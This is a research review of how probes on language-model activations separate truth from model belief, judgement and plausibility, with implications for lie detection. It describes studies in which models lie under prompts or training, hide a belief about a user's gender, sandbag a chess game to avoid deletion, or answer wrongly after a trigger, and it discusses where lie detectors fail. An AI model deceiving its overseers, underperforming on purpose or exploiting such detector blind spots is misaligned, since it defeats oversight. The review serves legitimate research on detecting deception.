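In Lu's film questions, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a difference-of-means probe would contain the whole correctness contrast and 0.44 of the judgement contrast. If the two contrasts have lengths of 1 and 3, as in the example, the probe would rank C above B.

### From mathematics to films and back

Lu fitted each direction on one subject and applied it unchanged to the conflict cases from the other. The table gives the AUC for each direction, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

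| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Probe trained on correctness labels: C above B | Judgement direction: C above B | Correctness direction: B above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
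| Qwen2.5-14B | mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The probe trained only on correctness labels followed the model's judgement in all eight transfers, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for ranking C above B. The judgement direction also transferred in every case, with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction, which should have ranked the correct answers first, scored 0.167 to 0.441. Seven of these eight scores were clearly below chance, and the eighth was not clearly different from chance.

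The same directions behaved similarly on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, although Lu had fitted nothing on either set. Across 16 tests, the judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823, and the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487.

Training and testing on the same subject seldom helped the correctness direction. Its AUC was below 0.5 in seven of eight cases, though two of those scores were within the margin of error. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where the direction ranked correct but rejected answers first with an AUC of 0.693. That model's activations therefore contained a correctness signal strong enough to outweigh its judgement on mathematics, but the direction failed on films.

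### How a correctness direction can score below chance

The correctness contrast compares answers with the same verdict, so it might seem to have removed the model's judgement altogether. But a yes-or-no verdict hides degrees of confidence. Suppose that a model's activations contain nothing about an answer except how confident the model is in it, and that average confidence is 0.95 in group A, 0.85 in C, 0.20 in B and 0.05 in D. The correctness contrast is then

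[(0.95 − 0.85) + (0.20 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.125

This is positive, so the correctness direction points towards higher confidence. On the conflict cases, it ranks the wrong answers (0.85) above the correct ones (0.20).

Real activations contain more than confidence, but an analysis of all four groups suggests something similar. Lu compared answers to the same question and estimated how much an answer's score on the correctness direction depended on whether it was correct and whether the model endorsed it. Endorsement had two to four times as much influence as correctness in every transfer. Among answers with the same verdict, correct ones still tended to score higher, which could be due to information about the facts or to finer differences in confidence.

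Testing a signal only on answers that the model misjudges also lowers the signal's score if it shares evidence with the model's verdict. For example, an internal signal might be right about 80 of 100 answers, and the model's verdict might agree with it 90% of the time, whether or not the signal is right. The verdict would then be wrong about 26 answers: 18 where it agrees with a wrong signal and 8 where it disagrees with a right one. The signal would be wrong on 69% of these 26 conflict cases, despite being right about 80% of all answers. Lu's scores are therefore evidence that these directions don't contain a separate, more reliable source of correctness, but they don't show that the directions are useless for finding true answers in general.

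The conflict cases are also unusual. Each comes from a question that the model answered both correctly and wrongly in eight attempts, and the model had to be confident about both answers. For OLMo 3 7B, only 362 of the 5,549 mathematics problems met these conditions. In the retained pairs, the four models' verdicts matched the facts for 55% to 75% of answers, where guessing would give 50%. Lu did not measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, or test models with more than 14 billion parameters. Lu also did not test classifiers more flexible than a difference between averages, which might find a better correctness signal in the same activations. Lu did not steer the models along these directions, so there is no evidence that the judgement direction causes the verdicts it predicts.

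### Endorsement is more than fluent wording

A model's self-judgement might only reflect low perplexity, with the model endorsing answers whose words were easy to predict. To check this, Lu measured the average log probability of the tokens in each response. In the film questions, it tended to be higher for correct answers the model rejected than for wrong answers it endorsed, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.69. The probe trained on correctness labels still ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher, so it cannot have been tracking the probability of the answer.

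In mathematics, the wrong but endorsed answers were usually the more probable ones, so fluency could explain part of the result. To correct for this, Lu used a linear formula to predict each direction's score from the response's probability and length, then subtracted the prediction. The judgement direction still had the higher AUC in all eight transfers, by 0.180 to 0.751, compared with 0.138 to 0.761 before the correction. Its lead fell most for OLMo 3 7B tested on mathematics, from 0.334 to 0.180.

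A habit of saying "Yes" does not explain the results either. For the multiple-choice questions, Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y and averaged over both ways of assigning them. The judgement direction kept its lead in all 16 tests, although four of these were inconclusive because the model rejected very few correct answers.

These controls do not show what the model's verdict depends on. A model may endorse an actor's name because it recalls the cast, because the name is familiar, or because the actor often plays such parts, and Lu's design does not distinguish between these possibilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides some evidence that plausibility matters. When the researchers showed a model wrong answers, its average stated confidence was 0.31 for the most plausible, 0.12 for less plausible ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones. The model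 changed 75% of the most plausible wrong answers and 99% of the unrelated ones. A probe that follows the model's self-judgement may therefore also favour plausible answers, even though neither the probe nor the model relies on token probability alone.

### A shared direction for "good" and "true"

The judgement direction may be part of a broader signal of approval. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which the model's activations varied most, and a statement's position on it correlated strongly with the model's choice (0.89). They then had the model judge simple facts about alphabetical order and found the corresponding direction. The statements' positions on the two directions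 had a correlation of 0.995.

The directions could be far from parallel despite this figure. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will place the statements in nearly the same relative positions. The model was also about to answer "right" or "wrong", so the direction may partly represent that answer.

Steering gives stronger evidence of a shared signal. Lu and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction they had found with value statements. This changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's verdicts on factual claims and the reasons it gave for them. One output, for example, justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by stating that *i* comes before *h*.

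In other cases, the steered model stated the relevant facts correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted them. A model can therefore retrieve a fact and still endorse a claim that conflicts with it, at least under steering. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of direction in eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than it matched the facts.

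A shared direction of this kind could also explain why the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on facts ranked descriptions of good behaviour above descriptions of bad behaviour. Judgements of truth and goodness may share a final step, in which the model accepts or rejects what it has read, even if the model does not confuse the two.

### Do activations contain more than the verdict?

If a truth signal only repeated the model's judgement, a probe could never do better than asking the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that a probe often can. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A linear classifier trained on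 the activations beat every output-based score they tested, including P(True), a form of self-judgement. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Each comparison used answers to a single question, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising easy questions. However, as with the probes on TruthfulQA, some of its lead over P(True) may have come from training on about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four subjects. It may have learned, for instance, that some record labels are correct answers more often than others. Lu's directions were tested on a subject that was not used to fit them. The two sets of results are compatible if activations contain some information about correctness that is specific to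 each subject, while the information that carries over to other subjects mostly follows the model's judgement.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal anything about its own mistakes that another model's activations do not. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a particular model would answer correctly. One probe read that model's activations, and others read different models' activations. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe reading one model's activations could predict another model's mistakes quite well.

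Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other wrongly, without retraining the probes. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons among the three main models. The advantage was small. In a version that included a larger fourth model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC on two of the three factual datasets, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that even the better probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. In mathematics, the model's own activations gave no advantage.

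The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from around layers 10 to 15 onwards, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the answer. But familiarity with the concepts in a question also accounted for a substantial part of the probes' predictions on factual questions, even when the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia page views alone predict many errors.

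Different models can also share a mistaken belief, since they learn from much of the same text. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 open models on the same true and false claims. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time when judged by their text outputs, and 9.1% of the time when judged by truth probes. The rate fell entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated between models as the errors in the outputs (0.28 against 0.25).

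The probes' errors were more correlated than they should have been if they came mainly from independent faults in fitting each probe. Misconceptions common to the models would produce correlated errors, as would a shared preference for plausible claims. The probes also often labelled a false claim true and its true opposite false, for example labelling "61 is larger than 72" true and "61 is smaller than 72" false. This looks like a consistent mistaken belief, although Gorbett and colleagues had trained the probes on both versions of each claim, which encourages consistent answers.

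### Tracking belief and tracking truth

A probe can follow the model's judgement without having failed, because a model has no access to the world except through its training and its prompt. Its activations can mark 197 as the wrong answer to 14 × 14 only if it has learned or computed something that favours 196. A signal that tracked a model's beliefs perfectly would therefore be wrong exactly where the model was wrong. If the model's beliefs were correct for 95% of the statements in a test set, the signal would be 95% accurate as a measure of truth, and only the remaining 5% could show that it tracked belief instead.

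Researchers can also separate belief from truth by changing what a model accepts while the facts stay the same. *Believe It or Not* did this by training models on artificial documents, after which probes classified many of the false claims as true. Sutradhar and Roger also trained models to accept false claims, and the models' activations no longer marked those claims as false. These models defended the claims in 47% to 55% of conversations in which a user challenged them, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The signal had changed along with the models' behaviour, even though the claims were still false.

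A truth probe may measure how much of an old belief survives such training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the false version of a fact, then subtracted a probe's average score for false statements about that fact from its average score for true ones. The larger the difference, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated test questions. The correlations across facts were 0.96 and 0.77 for two sets of questions. Every claim in the training was false, so factual truth alone could not explain why the results varied between facts. Surviving belief is one explanation, but the less plausible claims may also have been harder to teach and more disruptive to learn.

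Whether a signal should track the model's belief depends on its purpose. A lie detector should track what the model takes to be true. A detector of honest mistakes has to give a low score when the model is confidently wrong, which a signal that tracked only belief would never do. Such a detector has to find information that the model has but does not use in its verdict, as the classifier in *Inside-Out* apparently did for some questions.

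A model's verdict is also an imperfect measure of its belief. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72% of its own correct answers to Lu's film questions, which may reflect cautious answering more than a belief that the answers were wrong. *Inside-Out* and Lu's experiments both compare a signal with the model's verdict, so some of the conflicts they found could be between the model's belief and its verdict.

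## What does this mean for detecting lies?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Under this definition, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is lying if it believes the capital is Canberra, but making an error if it believes the capital is Sydney. In everyday use, lying usually also requires an intention to deceive, which is even harder to establish in a model than its beliefs.

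The table shows how three kinds of signal would treat four statements, if a low score sets off an alarm.

| Statement | What the model takes to be true | Signal that follows the facts | Signal that follows belief | Signal that follows plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baghdad is in China" (implausible lie) | Baghdad is in Iraq | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (plausible lie) | The capital is Canberra | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
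| "The village library shuts at six" (error, because the hours have changed) | It shuts at six | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the sun" (surprising truth) | It does | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |

A signal that tracks the model's beliefs catches both lies but not the error about the library. A signal that tracks the facts would also catch the error, but anyone using it to detect lies would wrongly accuse the model of lying. A signal that tracks plausibility misses the lie about Sydney and wrongly flags the statement about Venus.

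Lu's finding that probes trained on correctness mostly follow the model's judgement is therefore a bigger problem for detecting errors than for detecting lies. Plausibility makes both harder to detect, and is probably a bigger problem in practice than in tests, since a lie has to be believable to deceive anyone. Suppose a detector catches 95% of implausible lies and 10% of plausible ones. It would catch 86.5% of the lies in a test where nine in ten are implausible, but only 18.5% where nine in ten are plausible.

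### Detectors that read transcripts

To label an answer a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families across 12 settings. In some settings, models misstated facts while acting as a company's spokesperson, or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. In another, a chess program that faced deletion if it played too well chose a worse move and then defended it.

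Another model, GPT-5, checked the suspected lies against the correct answers and other background information. This changed about 25% of the labels, many of them in cases where a model had seemed to give in to a user's opinion. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original labels had counted some of these changes as lies.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per training set, and tested on the other half. Lies and honest answers were equally common.

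| Detector | Lies in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | Types later used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Types used in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | New types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted only | Various, depending on lie type and prompt | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | Various | 0.98–0.99 |

The fine-tuned detector was barely better at catching new types of lie than a model that was simply asked whether there was a lie. Training on a wider mix of lies did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. For example, training on one kind of lie in which a model denied having an ability helped with the chess games, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned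 the surface form of each setting.

Larger models were generally better at detecting lies, though not at every step up in size, and small ones performed near chance. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. Part of the large models' advantage may come from factual knowledge. A well-informed reader can spot a false statement without knowing what the speaker believed, which is enough to do well on a test where most false statements are lies.

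These detectors read text, not activations, so the result does not show that a truth probe would fail in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning on model outputs. The difficulty with labels also applies to probes. If one label in ten were wrong at random, among both lies and honest answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only 0.90. Some labels may also be systematically wrong, because a model playing a spokesperson might hold different beliefs while in the role. A detector trained on such labels could learn to recognise the role rather than lying.

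### Detectors that read activations

Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on the activations of models that were lying. One used factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other used the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" Their first test used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, with prompts that gave it various reasons to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, both probes tended to do better on more capable models.

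The second test used 13 models trained to hide something. One kind of model treated every user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table gives median results for the two tests on the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified.

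| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probes' scores contained more information about trained lies than the balanced accuracies suggest. An AUC of 0.75 is well above chance, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy came from the threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of ordinary conversations would trigger an alarm.

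"I don't have any information about your gender" is also a very plausible lie, since an honest assistant would normally say the same. The probe trained on instructions stayed near chance on this kind of lie, even when a prompt, rather than training, had produced the behaviour. The lie's plausibility could explain this result, but the probe had learned from statements about the world and may not have transferred to statements about what the model knows. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so plausibility did not stop it from working. Its later drop in accuracy seems to come from the training.

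### Does a probe follow the statement or the instruction?

When a model has to answer falsely, its next answer should be the opposite of the statement's truth value. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. One prompt described an honest assistant, one was neutral, and one described a dishonest assistant that had to answer incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral 7B complied less readily and was still right 92% of the time under the deceptive prompt.

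Long and colleagues compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. In Llama, the average features under the honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but those under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from them between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active almost only under one type of prompt, such as one at layer 16 for the honest prompt and another at layer 32 for the deceptive one.

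The shift shows that the activations reflect the instruction. Because these averages combine true and false statements, it does not show that the model represents Tokyo's location differently. The features could represent an intention to deceive, or little more than the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt.

The probes could predict the required answer under the honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. At layer 16 of Llama, for example, one type of probe was 83% accurate under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still represents the fact and reverses only the answer, in its later layers.

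However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the labels were reversed. If a direction *w* gives true statements higher scores than false ones, then −*w* gives false statements higher scores with the same accuracy. The results are therefore consistent with either a signal that stayed the same under both prompts or one that reversed with the instruction. Distinguishing the two would require training a single probe under the neutral prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one.

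*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind in a simple game. The model's prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the secret number from the required answer, because the two are always the same in those conversations. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the two add up to 1.

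Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions and trained a new probe for each, using only allies. With rivals, these probes' AUC for the secret number ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggests that some wordings reversed the signal. A single probe, trained under another wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the unchanged probe scored 0.986, although both scored 1.000 with allies. Whether a probe appeared to follow the truth or the instruction depended on how Jayabahu trained it.

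One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. On this model, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The truth was therefore still readable while the model lied. But the prompt stated the secret number, so the second probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

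Ordinary truth probes can also respond to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for sums such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Two versions of a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words had AUCs of 0.07 and 0.11, meaning they nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. These probes may be detecting whether a reply is acceptable in general, much like the shared direction for "good" and "true" that Lu, Song and Wang found.

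von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the true answer disobeyed an instruction. The new probe scored 1.00 on the test with brackets. It had practised on similar conflicts, so this shows that the activations contain a usable distinction between truth and obedience, but not that the probe would handle every other confusion.

Ying and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they placed true and false statements after a request to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on ordinary facts had an AUC of about 0.55, so they barely separated the true statements from the false ones. Probes that tracked whether the statements were true would have had an AUC well above 0.5, and probes that reversed their ratings because of the request would have had one well below it.

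### Beliefs from past eras

Role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie, because a model playing Charles Darwin can assert an outdated theory without deceiving anyone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examined what happens to the truth signal in such cases. For each of 15 historical characters, the researchers wrote two groups of statements that are false by today's standards. People of the character's time would have believed the first group, which for Darwin included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected the second, which covered similar topics.

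In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements gave the old beliefs an average score of −1.10, the other falsehoods −0.97, and statements that were accepted then and are still true +0.41. A second classifier, trained to separate old beliefs from other falsehoods, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003), as two random directions would be.

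The probe was therefore not measuring whether people of the time would have agreed with a statement. Old beliefs were once widespread and often appear in books, but this did not raise their average scores. That counts against the idea that a probe accepts any claim that many people have repeated. The average scores are better evidence for this than the angle, since ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to how probes behave.

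The researchers acknowledge that their truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood, and the right angle does not rule this out. Beliefs that seemed plausible to Victorians may not be plausible by the standards of a model's modern training text, which probably mentions the aether mostly to explain that it does not exist. The second classifier may also have learned to distinguish types of claim, because the old beliefs were largely superseded theories, whereas the other falsehoods included invented historical events.

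Even if the classifier did find a direction for era belief, present-day plausibility could lie along a different one. Suppose truth (*t*), present-day plausibility (*m*) and era belief (*e*) are directions of equal length at right angles to one another. A probe along *t* + *m* depends equally on truth and plausibility, but it is at right angles to *e*, because *t* · *e* and *m* · *e* are both zero. A test using falsehoods that seem plausible now would be more informative.

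The study mainly tested whether playing a character changes the truth signal. Prompting the model to play the role lowered scores for every kind of statement, but less for the character's beliefs (by 0.91) than for other falsehoods (by 1.88). Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the score of old beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended the old beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same period. The signal mostly kept tracking what the model would ordinarily accept. Under the bare definition, the character's false claims would therefore count as lies, even though the model is only playing a role.

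Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, had a larger effect. It can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised scores by 0.28 for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities, and the model defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on. Such claims, like the implanted facts in *Believe It or Not*, are closer to errors than to lies, and a detector that follows belief would become less likely to flag them.

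The role-playing study presented its statements as messages from a user. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used replies written by models, including some written in character as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed the honest reply and the character's reply after the same role prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. A truth probe trained on plain statements had an AUC of 0.61, but one trained on the same statements in a chat format reached 0.89. Much of the apparent failure under role-play therefore came from the format.

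### Plausible lies remain untested

In collections of lies, as in collections of true and false statements, the truthful text can also be the more probable text. In the role-playing data of von Klinski and colleagues, the honest reply was more probable than the character's false one in 83% of pairs, when they measured each reply's probability under the prompt that produced it. A detector that measured only text probability would have picked the honest reply in those pairs.

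A separate test reversed this relationship. The model's input was a quiz in which wrong answers usually appeared and earned points, which made a wrong answer to the next question far more probable than the right one. The two truth probes still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00. Five probes built to detect dishonesty or deception did much worse, with AUCs of 0.40 to 0.72. Training a probe on lies rather than plain facts can evidently make it more dependent on probability.

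This is the closest existing test of the prediction about plausible lies, but it does not settle whether the prediction is correct, because the false answers were implausible claims even though they were probable text. For example, the quiz made the model likely to output that 11 is not a prime number, but it did not make that claim fit what the model had learned about numbers.

No published benchmark appears to sort lies by plausibility. Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and lying replies from four open models, sorts the replies by how the researchers produced them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's settings. In one, models answer wrongly only after a trigger such as a man's first name. In the other, a prompt tells them to lie about Azaria and Mitchell's statements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a third setting,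 in which a model denies knowing the answer when a user states a harmful purpose. Hopkins and colleagues sort lies by type, and Cooney and colleagues vary the reasons for lying.

The prediction that a detector based on plausibility would miss plausible lies is therefore untested. Comparing the existing settings would not be enough to test it. "I don't know" is a far more believable lie than "Baghdad is in China", but the two also differ in form, subject and what led the model to lie. Any of these differences could explain why a detector caught one and missed the other.

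## How can a researcher tell which property a probe reads?

In collections of lies, plausibility varies along with form, subject and motive, and collections of true and false statements have the same problem. A researcher therefore needs a test designed to distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks plausibility. The researcher chooses statements that cover every combination of truth and plausibility, measures how plausible they are, and checks that the model knows the facts. The researcher then applies the probe, keeping it unchanged throughout the test. No published study appears to have taken all of these steps with one probe.

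### Choosing the statements

The test needs plausible truths, implausible truths, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods, preferably in equal numbers. An ordinary question can't supply all four. Asking for the capital of Australia gives one truth (Canberra), a plausible falsehood (Sydney) and many implausible ones, but no second truth that differs in plausibility. If a researcher takes the second truth from another subject, the groups may differ in subject as well as in truth and plausibility.

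Comparisons can separate truth from plausibility while keeping the same words. "Earth takes longer to orbit the sun than to spin once" is true and plausible, and swapping "orbit the sun" and "spin once" makes it false and implausible. "Venus takes longer to orbit the sun than to spin once" is plausible but false, and the same swap makes it true but implausible.

| Planet | "… takes longer to orbit the sun than to spin once" | "… takes longer to spin once than to orbit the sun" |
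|---|---|---|
| Earth | true, plausible | false, implausible |
| Venus | false, plausible | true, implausible |

Each planet and each word order appears in one true statement and one false one, so neither predicts truth by itself. There are similar cases in geography, such as Reno being west of Los Angeles although Nevada is east of California.

A researcher can also add misleading associations to the training text, and so control which claims the text makes plausible. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes experiments that varied the strength of such associations. The models, including larger ones, made consistent, confident errors that detectors based on confidence, consistency and internal activations missed. However, associations created this way may be simpler than those in natural text.

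### Measuring plausibility

The researcher should sort the statements by plausibility before seeing any probe scores. Three measures are available, and each misses something.

People can rate how likely a statement seems without looking it up. Raters who already know whether it is true will report what they know, so the researcher should ask them if they knew and leave those ratings out. Each rater should also see each statement only once, because repetition makes statements seem truer. Human ratings miss associations that only the model has. For example, most people have no expectations about an obscure town, but the model may have read about it many times.

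Perplexity reflects the model's own predictions. But it also rises with rare words and spelling mistakes, and it can be low just because a sentence ends in a common word. More seriously, a model that has memorised a surprising fact will predict it well. Low perplexity for the true statement about Venus could therefore mean that the model has memorised the fact, not that the fact fits what it has learned about planets in general. One remedy is to measure perplexity in a similar but smaller model that gets the question wrong.

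Co-occurrence counts show how often two names appear in the same passages of the training text. They require a model whose training text is public. Raw counts favour common names, so researchers often correct for frequency:

association = log₂ [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose that, out of a million passages, 50,000 mention Australia, 20,000 mention Sydney and 1,000 mention Canberra. Sydney appears with Australia in 10,000 passages and Canberra in 700. Sydney's raw count is about 14 times Canberra's, but its corrected score is lower, at 3.3 against 3.8. Neither measure captures what the passages assert, since "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" adds as much to the count as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

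Because the measures have different faults, the safest groups contain only statements on which they agree.

### Checking that the model has the fact

If a model has never learned how slowly Venus spins, a researcher can learn little about the probe from a low score for the true statement. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the model's knowledge by asking it each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, with some randomness in the answers. They dropped questions where the model's answers did not match the facts.

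The check is stronger if the questions differ in form from the test statements. A researcher could ask how many days Venus takes to spin once and how many it takes to orbit the sun. A model that answers 243 and 225 has the information needed to judge a test statement comparing the two, although it may not have combined the numbers by the end of that statement.

Passing the check is weak evidence of knowledge when the fact is ordinary and stronger evidence when it is surprising. A model that guesses the plausible answer will be right about Earth every time and wrong about Venus every time, so five correct answers about Venus are much harder to explain by guessing than five about Earth.

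This selection leaves only questions the model answers correctly, so the model's beliefs and the facts probably agree throughout. The test can separate truth from plausibility, but a researcher needs cases like Lu's, where the model endorses wrong answers or rejects right ones, to separate truth from the model's own judgement.

### Fitting the probe once

The researcher then fits the probe on a different set of statements, uses that set to choose the layer and threshold, and applies the probe unchanged to the four groups. If truth and plausibility always agree in the training statements, the labels cannot determine which one the probe should follow. Jayabahu calls such complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". The probe may still follow one more than the other, and its scores on statements where the two conflict will show which.

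Freezing the probe matters because refitting it can change the result even if the model stays the same. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, a refitted probe and a frozen one gave nearly opposite results on the same trials.

Training a new probe on all four groups instead tests whether the activations contain enough information to separate truth from plausibility. For a fair comparison, the new probe and the original need the same number of training examples. Jayabahu's probes trained on both allies and rivals had about twice as many examples as those trained on allies alone, so the extra data could explain some of their advantage.

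An average over groups can hide a simple rule. Two of Jayabahu's models lied to rivals in 47% and 54% of trials, which looks random. Jayabahu split the trials by the secret number and found that each model gave rivals the same answer regardless of the number.

### A worked example

Suppose that a frozen probe gives the following average scores. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
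|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| False | 0.4 | −1.4 |

The truth effect is the average difference between true and false statements of the same plausibility:

truth effect = [(2.0 − 0.4) + (0.6 − (−1.4))] / 2 = (1.6 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.8

The plausibility effect is the average difference between plausible and implausible statements with the same truth value:

plausibility effect = [(2.0 − 0.6) + (0.4 − (−1.4))] / 2 = (1.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.6

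The truth effect is 0.2 larger than the plausibility effect, which is also the difference between the scores for implausible truths (0.6) and plausible falsehoods (0.4). These two differences always match, because plausible truths and implausible falsehoods contribute equally to both effects and cancel when we subtract one effect from the other. The probe responds to truth, but it scores implausible truths only slightly higher than plausible falsehoods.

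Overall accuracy on an ordinary test set hides how poorly this probe classifies the conflict groups. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe labels a statement true if its score is above 0.5. It then classifies 93% of plausible truths and 97% of implausible falsehoods correctly, but only 54% of the statements in each conflict group (implausible truths and plausible falsehoods). If the conflict groups make up a tenth of the test set, as they might in an ordinary one, the probe's overall accuracy is 91%. If all four groups are the same size, it is 75%.

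If the two middle averages are swapped, so that plausible falsehoods score higher (0.6) than implausible truths (0.4), the probe's accuracy on the ordinary test set only falls from 91% to 90%. The AUC for ranking implausible truths above plausible falsehoods shows the change more clearly, falling from 0.56 to 0.44.

A researcher needs many statements to measure such a small margin. With 50 in each conflict group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true order could be reversed. Excluding zero takes about 200 in each group. The margin also depends on how implausible the truths are and how plausible the falsehoods are, so a researcher should publish the plausibility ratings with the scores.

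### Further controls

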